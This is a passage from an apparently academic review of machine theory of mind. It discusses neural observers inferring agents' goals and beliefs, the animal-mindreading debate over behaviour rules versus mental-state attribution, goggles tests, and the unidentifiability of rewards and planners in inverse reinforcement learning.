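Neither benchmark involves false beliefs, but competitive feeding experiments do. In these experiments, which psychologists developed for chimpanzees, a subordinate animal competes for food with a dominant one that may not have seen where the food is. *Standoff* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a grid-world test. A large and a small treat go into two of five boxes and may then move to other boxes, while a wall sometimes blocks the opponent's view. The opponent gets whichever box it wants, so the player should go for the small treat if the opponent knows where the large one is. If the large treat has moved without the opponent's knowledge, the player can usually take it.

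The opponent may have a true belief, a false belief or no belief about each treat, which makes nine combinations. A network trained on all nine chose the right box at least 97% of the time. When the researchers then trained it only on trials with no opponent or a fully informed one, it did poorly with uninformed or mistaken opponents. More generally, it did well on new combinations when the treat it should choose was the same as in training, and badly otherwise. We would expect this if the network had learned a rule such as "take the small treat if there is an opponent".

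When a network produces only a final choice, it is hard to tell where its reasoning fails. A year later, *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task* (Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda) divided the problem into modules. These compute where the treats are, when the opponent can see, what the opponent believes and which box it will choose. A parallel set does the same for the player. With hand-written rules in every module, the system always chose the right box. The researchers then replaced one module at a time with a small network, which learned only from whether the player's final choice was right.

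The networks for the opponent's beliefs were trained on simple cases, in which the opponent had missed one or both treats but held no false beliefs, and they generalized to cases with false beliefs. The networks that located the treats from the player's own viewpoint also generalized well. The module that worked out when the opponent could see was the weakest. After training on simpler cases, the system with this module was right in only 40% to 52% of complex cases, where chance was 20%.

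This module's task is easy, since it only has to report whether a wall blocks the opponent's view at each of five moments. The difficulty probably comes from how it learns. If every opponent in training is fully informed, a module that always reports a clear view still leads to the right choice, so it gets no error signal to learn from. The result also doesn't show whether a network could learn the whole process, because hand-written rules handled the other steps. Michelson and colleagues used simple feedforward networks and note that other kinds might generalize better.

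They also tried a remedy based on simulation theory, the idea that people understand others by imagining themselves in the same position. The player used the same networks for its own perceptions and beliefs as for the opponent's, so that it could learn about the opponent from its own experience. This did not consistently improve generalization. Unlike the opponent, the player sees everything, so it never experiences how missing an event leads to a false belief. To correct for this, they hid some moments from the player during training, but this helped only with locating the treats. Bianco and colleagues' observer did benefit from watching itself, but unlike this player, it was uncertain where its target was.

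### Other explanations for the failures

These failures are weaker evidence about whether observers represent minds than they appear to be, because the held-out tests in AGENT and the Baby Intuitions Benchmark change the layout and the task along with the agent. In AGENT, the agents always follow the same hand-written movement rules, and their preferences are drawn at random in the same way in training and test. On the five degrees of novelty, they are new individuals from a familiar population, placed in new surroundings. An observer might represent preferences well and still fail because it cannot work out how an agent would cross a chasm. Researchers could separate the effect of a new agent from that of a new layout by testing new agents in familiar layouts and familiar agents in new ones.

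Comparisons with the Bayesian models are also uneven. BIPaCK starts with solid objects, gravity, forces and a planner, and uses training only to adjust their settings. ToMnet-G had to learn all this from 1,920 training trials, and Shu and colleagues write that training on AGENT alone will not be enough. A trial type that is new to ToMnet-G is hardly new to BIPaCK. BIPaCK's advantage could come from its physics or its planner. Testing a network with the same physics engine but no planner would help show how much the planner contributes.

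The Bayesian solution to the Baby Intuitions Benchmark has similar advantages. It received exact positions instead of video, and its designers tuned its surprise ratings on 220 artificial episodes that included implausible behavior, which is absent from the benchmark's training data. For these reasons, Bortoletto and colleagues declined to compare IRENE with it. The model also assumes that agents have stable preferences and move more or less efficiently, as the benchmark's agents do. It could only describe an agent that always follows the right-hand wall as inefficient.

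Poor perception is a less convincing explanation, although it can lower scores. When Gandhi and colleagues showed Video-RNN the same tests in 3D, its accuracy in recognizing efficient paths fell from 99.2% to 66.3%. But ToMnet-G and IRENE received the positions, shapes or colors of objects directly and still had trouble with preferences. They lacked a reliable way to predict an agent's next choice from its past ones.

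### Cooperation with unfamiliar partners

Some researchers test an agent's model of other agents through zero-shot coordination, in which the agent must cooperate with a partner it has never met, without further training. They usually measure how well the team does. In the cooking game Overcooked, for example, the team earns points for every soup it delivers. An agent that fetches onions, cooks, serves and keeps out of the way can earn points with many partners without predicting any of them. Even in a kitchen where one player must pass onions across a counter, a player that always puts onions on the counter can work with any partner that picks them up.

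The same problem affects *MetaMind* (Wang, Shelim and colleagues, 2026), whose agents learn to infer goals and beliefs from their own past actions and then apply the same method to other agents. In combat scenarios from the video game *StarCraft II*, MetaMind's few-shot generalization was 2.4 times better than that of earlier models that share information during training. Its inferences may well be useful, but better team performance cannot show that they are correct. MetaMind checks an inferred goal and belief by testing whether they would reproduce the observed actions, and several different pairs could pass. It also computes an agent's belief partly from its goal, so the two are not fully separate.

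*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* describes how a single agent trained with many partners tends to settle on one policy that works reasonably well with all of them. The paper illustrates the drawback with a game in which a fixed policy does badly. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and signals it to Bob with one of four letters, using a private code. Bob can guess the number or pass. He gains a point for a correct guess and loses one for a wrong guess, and he learns the true number after each round.

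If all codes are equally common, a Bob who never adapts is right a quarter of the time and loses half a point per guess on average, so he should always pass and score zero. A Bob who remembers each letter's meaning and passes only on letters he has not seen would score about 12 points on average. A high score therefore shows that Bob has adapted to his partner, but he can do this with a table of four letters and their meanings, without representing what Alice wants or believes.

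The paper's own method groups the training partners by how well they work together and trains a specialist for each group. With a new partner, it infers the partner's intentions and uses the specialist for the group that matches best. In Overcooked, this did at least as well as a single generalist in six of seven kitchens, and in all seven when players could see only part of the kitchen. Its actions also matched those of the new partner's original teammate more often than the generalist's did, which is more direct evidence of adaptation than the score. But choosing the most similar group is interpolation, and the ten test partners were trained with the same method as the ten training partners, only with different rewards.

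The standard method recognizes 44 intentions. When the researchers replaced these with the game's six basic actions, so that the method only predicted what the partner would do next, average performance fell only slightly. For choosing a suitable specialist, predicting behavior worked nearly as well as using intention labels.

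## Could rules about behavior generalize just as well?

In the two-room example, an observer that relies on similarity predicts the wrong room for the pear-seeker that missed the swap. But an observer could predict the right room with the simple rule that an agent goes where its usual fruit was last in its line of sight. This rule refers only to things an outsider can record, such as the agent's past choices and what was in its line of sight. Psychologists and philosophers have long argued over whether such rules could explain everything that animals and infants seem to know about other minds. Most of their arguments also apply to trained networks.

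### The logical problem

The debate is mainly about chimpanzees. In experiments from 2000 onward, subordinate chimpanzees avoided food that a dominant rival could see or had seen someone hide, and went for food the rival hadn't seen. Many researchers concluded that chimpanzees understand what others see. Daniel Povinelli, Jennifer Vonk and Derek Penn objected that such experiments cannot provide evidence for this, even in principle. Their objection is known as the logical problem. Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, rejects it but sets out the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

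1. No animal perceives another's mental state directly. To attribute a state m, it must infer m from observable circumstances s.
2. To predict a behavior b, it must also know that m leads to b.
3. An animal that knows both of these things also knows that s leads to b.
4. The direct link from s to b gives the same predictions as the route through m.
5. Correct predictions are therefore no evidence that the animal used m.

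In *Povinelli's Problem and Introspection*, Roche describes a child who predicts that her dog will run to a bone across the yard. She may think that the dog sees the bone. Or she may only have noticed that its eyes are open and that nothing stands between it and the bone, and have learned that the dog runs in such cases. The philosopher Robert Lurz turned this kind of replacement into a general method, which takes any explanation in terms of mental states, finds the cues on which attributing those states would rest, and links the cues directly to the behavior.

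The recipe also works for the two rooms. An observer that attributes mental states starts from the facts that the agent has chosen pears before and that the pear was in room 2 when the agent last saw it. It infers that the agent wants the pear and believes the pear is in room 2, so it predicts room 2. An observer that uses the rule predicts room 2 directly from the same facts. The three kinds of agent in training all follow the rule, so an observer could learn it from them. A correct prediction for the left-out pairing rules out interpolation and the additive model, but not this rule.

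An observer that passes has still probably separated what the agent tends to choose from where the agent last saw it. The rule handles a new pairing only because it has separate slots for the agent's usual fruit and the place where that fruit was last in view. A list of narrower rules, such as "apple-seekers that missed the swap go to room 1", would not cover the new agent. Passing does not settle whether the content of the second slot is a belief.

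Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly call such a quantity a registration. An agent registers an object at the place where the agent last encountered it, and acts as if the object were still there. They regard tracking registrations as a minimal theory of mind. But Heyes (2014), in *Animal mindreading*, points out that they define registrations by observable relations between agents, objects and places, so one could equally describe tracking them as using a set of behavior rules.

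Registrations and beliefs lead to different predictions when an agent mistakes one thing for another. If an agent looking for a pear mistakes a green apple for one, the rule predicts that it will go where the pear was, but the agent walks to the apple. The predictions also differ if someone tells the agent about the swap while it is outside. The rule then predicts the old room, and the agent goes to the new one. A defender of rules can cover these cases, but each one requires another rule.

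### One variable or many links

The psychologist Andrew Whiten argued that a growing list of rules eventually becomes less plausible than a single variable. Heyes explains his idea with thirst. A rat that has gone without water, eaten dry food or been injected with salt will press a lever for water more often, drink more, and tolerate more bitter quinine in the water. Linking each cause directly to each effect takes nine links, but six are enough if all three causes feed into one variable, thirst, which drives all three effects. Whiten called such a variable an intervening variable and suggested that an animal that attributes knowledge uses one too, treating many different signs as evidence that a rival knows where the food is and drawing many consequences from that one conclusion.

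With n cues and k behaviors, separate rules need n × k links and a shared variable needs n + k:

| Cues | Behaviors | Separate links | Links through one variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 20 |

The shared variable is simpler than separate rules when (n − 1)(k − 1) is greater than 1. The two-room example has one sign that an agent missed the swap, being outside, and one behavior to predict, the choice of room, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer a variable for what the agent knows. It would give a reason if agents could also miss the swap because they were asleep or facing away, and if the observer also had to predict whether an agent would hesitate at the door or search the other room afterward.

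Whiten's idea also leads to a test. Suppose the observer learns from one kind of behavior that agents miss events in the dark. If it has a shared variable, all its other predictions about agents in the dark will change too, whereas if it has separate rules, it must learn a new link for each behavior. Penn and Povinelli themselves accept that an animal attributes mental states, in a minimal sense, if it treats outwardly different situations as equivalent because the same mental state underlies them.

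Heyes doubts that transfer to a new cue is enough, and illustrates this with an imaginary chimpanzee, Arthur. Arthur has learned to avoid a hiding place if a dominant rival hid the food there or watched someone else hide it. He then sees the rival watching a third chimpanzee glance repeatedly at the place, and he stays away. He may have concluded that the rival knows about the food, or he may have generalized from hiding to glancing because the two look rather alike. He may also have often seen the two together, so that glancing reminds him of hiding, which is a kind of indirect association that rats form.

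A network could take the same shortcut if the new cue resembles an old one or occurred alongside it in training. In a simulation, researchers can prevent both by making darkness look nothing like a closed door and ensuring the two never occur together.

### What parsimony can decide

Simplicity can also count against attributing mental states. Povinelli and Vonk argue that an animal that reasons about minds needs all the knowledge of behavior that a rule-follower has, plus an extra step, and that we can drop this step without losing any predictions. *Snipping or Editing?* (Andrews, 2016) discusses the philosopher Elliott Sober's attempt to use an experiment instead of competing intuitions.

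Sober's proposal combines two tasks that chimpanzees had already done separately. In one, they could steal food through a transparent or an opaque tunnel, and they overwhelmingly chose the opaque one. In the other, they could use a noisy or a quiet trapdoor, and overwhelmingly chose the quiet one. An animal with separate rules for gaze and noise has no reason to connect the two choices. An animal that thinks about whether its competitor will notice should tend to get both right or both wrong. If T is choosing the opaque tunnel, D is choosing the quiet trapdoor and s is everything the animal can observe, separate rules imply

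P(T and D | s) = P(T | s) × P(D | s),

while a shared variable makes the left side larger.

Suppose a chimpanzee makes each choice correctly 80% of the time. If it uses a separate rule for each choice, it will get both right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of paired trials. Now suppose instead that in 60% of trials it considers whether the competitor will notice and makes both choices correctly, and in the rest it makes each choice at random. Each choice is still correct 80% of the time, but both are correct in 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 70% of trials. Researchers would need many trials to detect such a small difference. They would also have to rule out other common causes, such as alertness that varies from day to day.

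Andrews's deeper objection is that a rule-follower could also connect gaze and noise, through a concept such as detection. Detection doesn't require a mind, since litmus paper detects acid. A chimpanzee could learn that stealing fails when the competitor detects it, and that both transparent tunnels and noisy doors lead to detection. It would have the same experience as a chimpanzee that attributes noticing to the competitor, and its choices would be correlated in the same way. Sober's test can therefore show that an animal uses one variable for both tasks, but not that the variable stands for a mental state.

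Andrews takes this as a reason to give up the contrast. She argues that in certain cases, knowing the regularities in behavior is the same as knowing about mental states. If she is right, an observer that groups the right situations and draws the right consequences in those cases counts as knowing about mental states. Researchers could also give a version of Sober's test to trained networks, but since a trained network usually gives the same output for the same input, they would have to compare many networks trained from different random seeds. They would check whether the networks that correctly predict one consequence of a missed event also tend to predict the others correctly.

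### Is the problem special to minds?

Halina argues that the logical problem is a version of a general puzzle about science that the philosopher Carl Hempel called the theoretician's dilemma. If a theory uses unobservable entities to connect one set of observations with another, one can always drop the entities and keep the connections, though Hempel did not conclude that scientists should do so. Similarly, an animal that successfully attributes mental states must start from observable cues and end with a prediction of behavior, so a rule linking the cues directly to the behavior could always account for its success. No single experiment could exclude such a rule, so the failure of existing experiments to do so is not a special defect.

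Halina instead recommends looking at many experiments together, using two methods described by John Stuart Mill. The method of difference changes what a rival can see while keeping the surroundings as similar as possible. The method of agreement varies the surroundings while keeping what the rival can see the same. Chimpanzees treat a rival as not seeing an object when the rival faces away, has its eyes closed or is behind an opaque barrier. If these situations have nothing in common except that the rival can't see the object, the chimpanzees are probably responding to that.

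Lurz thinks they do have something in common, because in all of them the rival lacks a direct line of gaze to the object. Halina accepts that a common cue would undermine the inference, but maintains that researchers have controlled for such cues. The disagreement is sharper for simulated agents. In the mazes of *Machine Theory of Mind*, an agent with a five-by-five view sees exactly the cells within that block. Its position always determines what it sees, so an experimenter using the method of agreement has nothing to vary. The experimenter would have to add darkness, closed eyes or screens to test whether an observer treats them all alike.

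Halina also repeats a complaint by Logan Fletcher and Peter Carruthers that the rule account explains new findings only after the fact, by inventing another rule. This is a serious weakness in the debate about chimpanzees, whose past experience nobody has recorded, but less serious for trained observers. Researchers have every training episode, so they can work out before a test which rules fit the training data and what each one predicts. An observer that follows the rule "where the fruit was when last in view" will make the wrong prediction when another agent tells the observed agent about the swap. If the observer gets such cases right without having seen any like them, it isn't following that rule, and a defender of the rule account has to explain how it could have learned a better one.

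### What it means to represent a mental state

Buckner argues in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading* that the two sides disagree partly because they have never agreed on what it takes to represent anything. People recognize cows by their looks, their mooing and the smell of manure, so the concept of a cow is more reliably triggered by these signs than by actual cows. A horse in a good enough costume would fool us. Yet nobody concludes that people represent only the signs. Someone who claims that chimpanzees detect seeing through line of gaze, and therefore don't represent it, has to explain why the same argument doesn't apply to people's concept of a cow.

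Buckner illustrates the difficulty with an experiment that Lurz designed to avoid it. A subordinate chimpanzee learns that its dominant rival takes real yellow bananas and ignores fake orange ones. It separately learns, using toys, that a red transparent screen makes yellow things look orange. In the test, the rival can see a yellow banana only through the red screen. Lurz reasons that a chimpanzee that only tracks line of gaze will expect the rival to take the banana, while one that attributes appearances will expect the rival to ignore it. Buckner replies that the chimpanzee could also have learned to treat "yellow behind red" as equivalent to "orange in the open", because the two at first prompt the same actions. A chimpanzee using this more elaborate rule would also expect the rival to ignore the banana, without attributing an appearance.

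Whether the elaborate rule already counts as attributing a mental state depends on one's theory of representation. On some theories, even a state that responds only to line of gaze represents seeing, if the state is useful because line of gaze indicates seeing. Buckner prefers a stricter account, based on an idea from the philosopher Fred Dretske, in which a state represents more than its present cues if the animal can revise those cues. On this account, a chimpanzee represents seeing if it can learn new signs of seeing, learns them because they indicate seeing, and combines them with old signs in new situations. It doesn't have to do this with every possible sign.

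This report defines mental-state attribution as having separate variables for goals and beliefs that jointly explain actions. That definition does not settle the question either. An observer with one variable for the fruit an agent usually seeks and another for where the agent last saw it satisfies the definition if the second variable counts as a belief. By Buckner's standard, that depends on how the observer handles agents that learn about a swap by hearing the fruits move or by being told. If, after training on a few such agents, the observer updates the same variable and all its predictions about them change accordingly, the variable tracked more than the agent's line of sight.

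### Learning about a barrier from one's own experience

Heyes agrees that theory is part of the trouble, but is more hopeful about experiments. She thinks appealing to behavior rules allows too many rival explanations, since anyone can make up a rule without evidence that any animal uses it. She thinks it also leaves out rival explanations that common sense would not suggest. In one experiment, adults counted the dots on the walls of a pictured room more slowly when a human figure in the picture could see fewer dots than they could. They seemed to be automatically tracking what the figure saw. Heyes and colleagues replaced the figure with an arrow and found an equally strong effect, which suggests the figure had merely directed attention to one side.

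Heyes uses a 1990 experiment to show how a transfer test can expose a rule. Two chimpanzees learned to trust a person who had been in the room when someone hid food, rather than a person who had been outside. The experimenters then kept both people in the room, one with a bag over his head. Over 30 trials the chimpanzees preferred the person without the bag, but they performed at chance in the first five, so they had probably learned a second rule during the test. Networks whose weights stay fixed at test, like ToMnet, can't learn a new rule through further training, although they may still learn one from examples in their input.

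Heyes proposed the goggles test in 1998 to separate seeing from its usual outward signs, building on a dissertation from 1975. An animal first tries looking through two screens or pairs of goggles that differ visibly only in color, and learns that the red one is transparent and the blue one opaque. It then watches another individual behind one of the two and has to predict what that individual will do. Because the animal has never seen others use either one before, it has had no chance to link the color directly to their behavior and has to draw on what it could see itself.

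### Results from infants, apes, ravens and dogs

In 2011, psychologists in London and Budapest gave the test to 36 infants aged 18 months. Half tried out opaque black blindfolds, and the others tried identical-looking ones they could see through. The infants then watched a video in which a puppet put a toy in the left of two boxes, an actor put on a blindfold, and the puppet took the toy away. When the actor removed the blindfold and was about to reach, 14 of the 18 infants who had tried the opaque blindfold looked first toward the left box, compared with 6 of the 18 who had tried the see-through one (p = 0.018). Both groups watched the same video, so a rule based only on its events cannot explain the difference.

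Results with chimpanzees are mixed. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments by Karg and colleagues (2015). In one, knowing whether a person's mask was opaque or see-through made no difference to whether chimpanzees followed that person's gaze. In the other, chimpanzees could steal food from boxes whose lids looked equally opaque during the test, and they preferred the box whose lid they knew from experience would block the experimenter's view.

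Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent’s action*, adapted the infant experiment for 29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and 4 orangutans. Each ape saw objects disappear behind a white cloth barrier that was either opaque or, from close up, translucent. In the video, a person in an ape costume hid an object in one box while an actor watched. The actor then went behind the barrier, and the costumed figure moved the object to the second box before removing it altogether. Afterward, the actor reached toward a point between the boxes for six seconds. The researchers measured

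(time looking at first box − time looking at second box) / (total time looking at both).

Only 30 apes looked at either box during those seconds. The 13 that knew the barrier as opaque looked longer at the first box, where the actor had last seen the object. The 17 that knew it as translucent showed no preference, and the two groups differed significantly (p = 0.033). The groups' first looks did not differ significantly (p = 0.46), so the evidence comes from only one of two measures, in a modest sample. The looking test has also been hard to replicate in humans, especially the version used here. However, a habit of looking at the object's last location would have drawn the apes to the second box.

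Ravens steal each other's hidden food, and they hide their own faster when others are watching. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, taught ravens to look through a peephole into the next room and find food that a person had hidden there. Later, nine ravens hid food with the peephole open while recorded raven sounds came from that room. They finished faster (p = 0.012) and returned less often to improve the hiding places (p = 0.024) than when live ravens were next door but the window and peephole were closed. No rival was visible during the recordings, so the birds could not have followed anyone's gaze.

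Bugnyar and colleagues argue that if the ravens had found the recordings strange, they would have been generally cautious, and they were not. The ravens used more hiding places out of view of the open peephole than within view (2.78 on average, against 1.78), but the difference was not significant. The birds therefore behaved as if someone might be watching, but did not show that they had worked out what the watcher could see.

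Lonardo and colleagues tested whether pet dogs could use their own experience of looking into two colored tunnels, one with a transparent screen inside and one with an opaque screen, to judge what a person could see. The dogs failed in both experiments. In the first, 23 of 32 dogs later chose the transparent tunnel first when they wanted to watch a person on the other side, so most remembered which tunnel was which. Yet the dogs followed the person's gaze toward a bucket just as much when the opaque screen blocked the person's view. In the second, 60 other dogs could steal forbidden treats. They showed no preference for the treat the person could not see, though they hesitated longer when the person was in the room.

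This may mean that dogs don't apply their own visual experience to people. But the person in the first experiment had put the buckets in place and knew about them anyway. In the second, the dogs could take both treats without consequences. Chimpanzees failed the gaze-following test but passed the stealing test, so a single failure is weak evidence about what a species can do.

### What passing a goggles test leaves open

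Critics have proposed rules about behavior that would let an animal pass even this test. Lurz and the psychologist Josef Perner suggest that the animal learns only that a screen is transparent, and applies what it already knows about how others behave when nothing opaque is in the way. Andrews suggests that a chimpanzee that has worn opaque goggles knows that it can't do much while wearing them, and expects that others can't either. Penn and Povinelli answer that a person in opaque goggles could still hand over food, so a chimpanzee that expects no response to begging must realize that the person doesn't know what is going on. Andrews replies that the chimpanzee could think of this as a lack of information rather than as a mental state.

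Roche adds that an animal might use its own experience in a rule without attributing that experience to anyone else. For example, it might follow the rule "if I can't see through a screen, others behind it will search in the old place". Such an animal would have some access to its own mind but not to anyone else's. Heyes admits that Lurz's and Perner's proposals about transparency are coherent, but replies that they become serious rivals only when there is independent evidence that animals use such concepts, or at least an experiment that could look for it.

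The rules that can still explain the results of the goggles test are quite different from the ones that started the debate. Kano and colleagues note that the original rule, that agents search for things where they last saw them, now has to include a property of the barrier that the subject discovered for itself. The rule then contains a quantity that changes with the subject's own experience, applies to other individuals and is used to predict where they will search. This quantity plays much the same role as a variable for what the other individual has seen.

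### A goggles test for a trained observer

ToMnet could not take such a test, because it receives the whole maze as input and has no viewpoint of its own. A suitable observer would have to move through the rooms with a limited view. In training, it would explore colored screens alone and learn which ones it can see through. It would also watch other agents behind ordinary walls and windows to learn how a blocked view affects behavior, but it would never watch an agent behind a colored screen. Researchers can guarantee this in a simulation, whereas with infants and apes they can only try to exclude such experience.

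In the test, a pear-seeker stands behind a red screen while the fruits change places. If the observer has found red screens transparent, it should predict room 1, where the pear is now. If it has found them opaque, it should predict room 2. Researchers can show the same recording after both kinds of experience, so an observer that ignores its own experience will be right exactly half the time, whatever rule it applies to the recording. The screens must not differ in other ways. If some also slowed the observer down, for example, it could learn what agents can do behind a screen rather than what they can see.

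Two observers discussed earlier meet some of these conditions. Bianco and colleagues' observer learned about beliefs from its own searches and applied what it learned to other agents. Michelson and colleagues' player used the same networks for its own perceptions and its opponent's, and it missed some events itself during part of its training. Neither observer had to find out for itself whether a new kind of barrier was transparent and then predict what another agent behind it would do.

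A failure would be hard to interpret, because this training doesn't reward the network for connecting its own blocked view with another agent's behavior. Researchers could add episodes in which the observer tries a screen and then watches others behind it, but the network could then learn the connection as one more regularity, which is Roche's rule. A more sensitive version of the goggles test that Heyes describes would avoid this problem. After exploring the screens alone, half of the networks would train on agents that behave as if they saw what the observer would see through each screen, and the other half on agents that behave the opposite way. Both groups would have an equally simple regularity to learn, so if the first group learned it faster, the networks must already have been applying their own experience of the screens to other agents.

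## Do past trajectories determine an agent's goals and beliefs at all?

Researchers know what a simulated agent wants and believes, but the observer sees only its trajectories. Several combinations of goal and belief may fit those trajectories equally well. If so, an observer could predict the agent correctly and still attribute the wrong goal and belief to it.

Suppose an agent crosses the kitchen and opens an empty cupboard. It may want tea and believe that the cupboard contains some. It may want to be at the cupboard, perhaps because the spot is warm. Or it may go there every morning out of habit. Further observations can separate these accounts:

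| What happens | Wants tea, expects it there | Wants to be at the cupboard | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finds the cupboard empty | Searches elsewhere | Stays | Carries on with its routine |
| The next morning, it sees someone put tea on the table | Goes to the table | Goes to the cupboard | Goes to the cupboard |
| A chair blocks its usual path | Walks around the chair | Walks around the chair | Stops at the chair |

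Other differences are harder to detect. If tea is worth u to an agent that thinks the cupboard contains tea with probability p, the walk is worthwhile when p × u exceeds the effort. An agent with p = 0.9 and u = 2 makes the same choice as one with p = 0.3 and u = 6, because both expect to gain 1.8. Putting tea in plain sight at various distances would distinguish them, because the second agent would walk three times as far for it. No observation could distinguish an agent from one that gives both tea and effort twice the weight, but this ambiguity is harmless because the two have the same preferences.

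An agent's beliefs can also make its desires hard to infer. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) considers an agent that takes a roundabout route to a vegetarian café in a neighborhood where the noodle shop is closed. The agent may have wanted noodles and thought the shop was open, it may have avoided a tempting donut store on the direct route, or it may simply have strayed. If it knew the shop was closed, its route reveals nothing about how much it likes noodles.

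*Behavioral Inference at Scale* (Starace and Soule, 2025) tested how well trained classifiers could infer the motivations and moral outlooks of language-model agents from their behavior. The agents played 36 characters, each with one of four motivations, such as wealth or speed, and one of nine outlooks, such as "lawful good". The classifiers identified the motivation in 98% to 100% of cases but the outlook in only 34%, compared with 11% by chance. The outlooks are values rather than beliefs about facts, and better classifiers might identify them more often. But one agent with the outlook "chaotic evil" reported a prison warden's abuse to the authorities, and if an outlook doesn't affect what an agent does, no observer can infer it from behavior.

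Doering and colleagues likewise write that any finite record of behavior fits many combinations of mental states, and they don't claim that we can identify beliefs and desires from behavior alone. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that if several similar beliefs lead to the same predictions in every situation we care about, there may be no fact about which of them a system has.

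### Splitting behavior into a reward and a planner

A simple habit cannot explain why an agent walks around a chair, but a habit with an entry for every situation could explain anything the agent does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this observation into a theorem. They write an agent's policy as

π = p(R),

where R is the agent's reward function and p is its planner, which turns rewards into behavior. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. In this notation, an agent's false beliefs are part of its planner, so a policy that doesn't determine the planner doesn't determine the beliefs either.

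Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof is very short, because a planner may ignore the reward and always return the same policy. They also construct specific pairs that produce exactly the same behavior as the true planner and reward:

| Planner | Reward | What the agent would be like |
|---|---|---|
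| Ignores the reward and always returns π | Zero for everything | It wants nothing and acts from habit |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action in π, 0 for all others | It wants to make exactly the moves it makes |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action in π, 0 for all others | It dislikes every move it makes and always picks the worst |
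| The true planner, applied to the reward with its sign reversed | The true reward with its sign reversed | It wants to avoid tea and plans so badly that it always finds some |

More observations of the agent would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy. The observer can predict every action and still has no basis for choosing among these minds.

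Scientists often choose among theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward, and argue that this preference does not exclude the strange pairs:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can compute the policy by applying one to the other, which takes very little extra code. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
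2. Given a program for the policy, a few more lines are enough to construct any of the first three pairs in the table. These pairs are therefore about as simple as a pair can be.
3. Reversing the signs of the true planner and the true reward also takes very little code. The reversed pair is therefore about as simple as the true one.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible account of a person would probably be longer, because it has to specify the person's biases. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The argument also depends on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible account has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which the steps above take little code, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable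 language.

If many agents share a planner but behave differently, an observer trained on them can rule out a planner that ignores the reward. But the reversed pair still fits, because reversing the shared planner and every agent's reward leaves all their behavior unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people, who often agree about what others want, must share assumptions about rationality that they did not learn from observation alone.

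### What assumptions about rationality provide

Inverse planning rules out the reversed mind by assuming that agents plan well apart from some noise. Under this assumption, an agent that reliably takes the shortest route to tea must want tea. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that if an agent always acts optimally, watching it in a small number of well-chosen environments is enough to determine its rewards, apart from harmless differences such as scale. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove a similar result in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* for agents whose choices contain a particular kind of randomness. These agents' rewards can be recovered up to a constant from their behavior in sufficiently different environments or under two different discount factors.

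A classic theorem by Leonard Savage also covers beliefs. *General agents contain world models* (2025) explains that the theorem can be used to fit a unique utility function and a unique set of beliefs to an agent's choices if those choices satisfy certain axioms of rationality.

These results can mislead an observer if the agent is biased. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. An observer that assumes good planning might conclude that the student wanted to lose sleep and submit late, when in fact the student underestimated how long the work would take. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) studies agents that are wrong about what their actions will do. Standard methods infer the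 wrong rewards because they assume that these agents understand their surroundings, but a method that first estimates the agents' beliefs can infer the rewards accurately.

Evans and colleagues show how much an inferred preference can depend on the assumed planner. An agent eats at a donut store twice and at the vegetarian café once. A model that allows only random errors infers that the agent prefers donuts. Their proposed model also allows for temptation, where a nearby treat can override a plan, and gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café based on the same three trajectories. This probability rises further if the prior makes large random errors less likely.

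Even a slightly wrong assumption can lead to a very wrong reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies in the same order. If the observer is wrong about the agent's discount factor by any amount, however small, the inferred reward can differ from the true one by about 0.5, which they describe as very large. The reason is that some changes to a reward have no effect on behavior. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state. To an observer that assumes a discount factor γ′, the rewards

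R(s, a, s′) and R(s, a, s′) + γ′Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

are interchangeable. The observer expects the added terms to cancel along any path, except for a constant that depends only on the starting state. But if the agent's true discount factor is γ, each later visit to a state leaves behind (γ′ − γ)Φ(s), discounted for the delay. With γ′ = 0.91, γ = 0.90 and Φ(s) = 1,000, reaching s on the first step adds 10 to the total. Since Φ can be as large as one likes, so can the error.

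This is a worst case, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards might avoid it. They also find that if an agent chooses better actions with higher probability, as Baker and colleagues' planner does, the observer can be wrong about how noisy the agent is and still infer the right reward.

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead of assuming it. They assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar environments. The reversed mind still fits, so they also had to assume either that the agent is close to optimal or that its rewards in some tasks are known. In their experiments, learning the planner sometimes gave better results than assuming the wrong one. But the learned planner was a neural network that could plan only approximately, and this hurt the results more than learning the biases helped.

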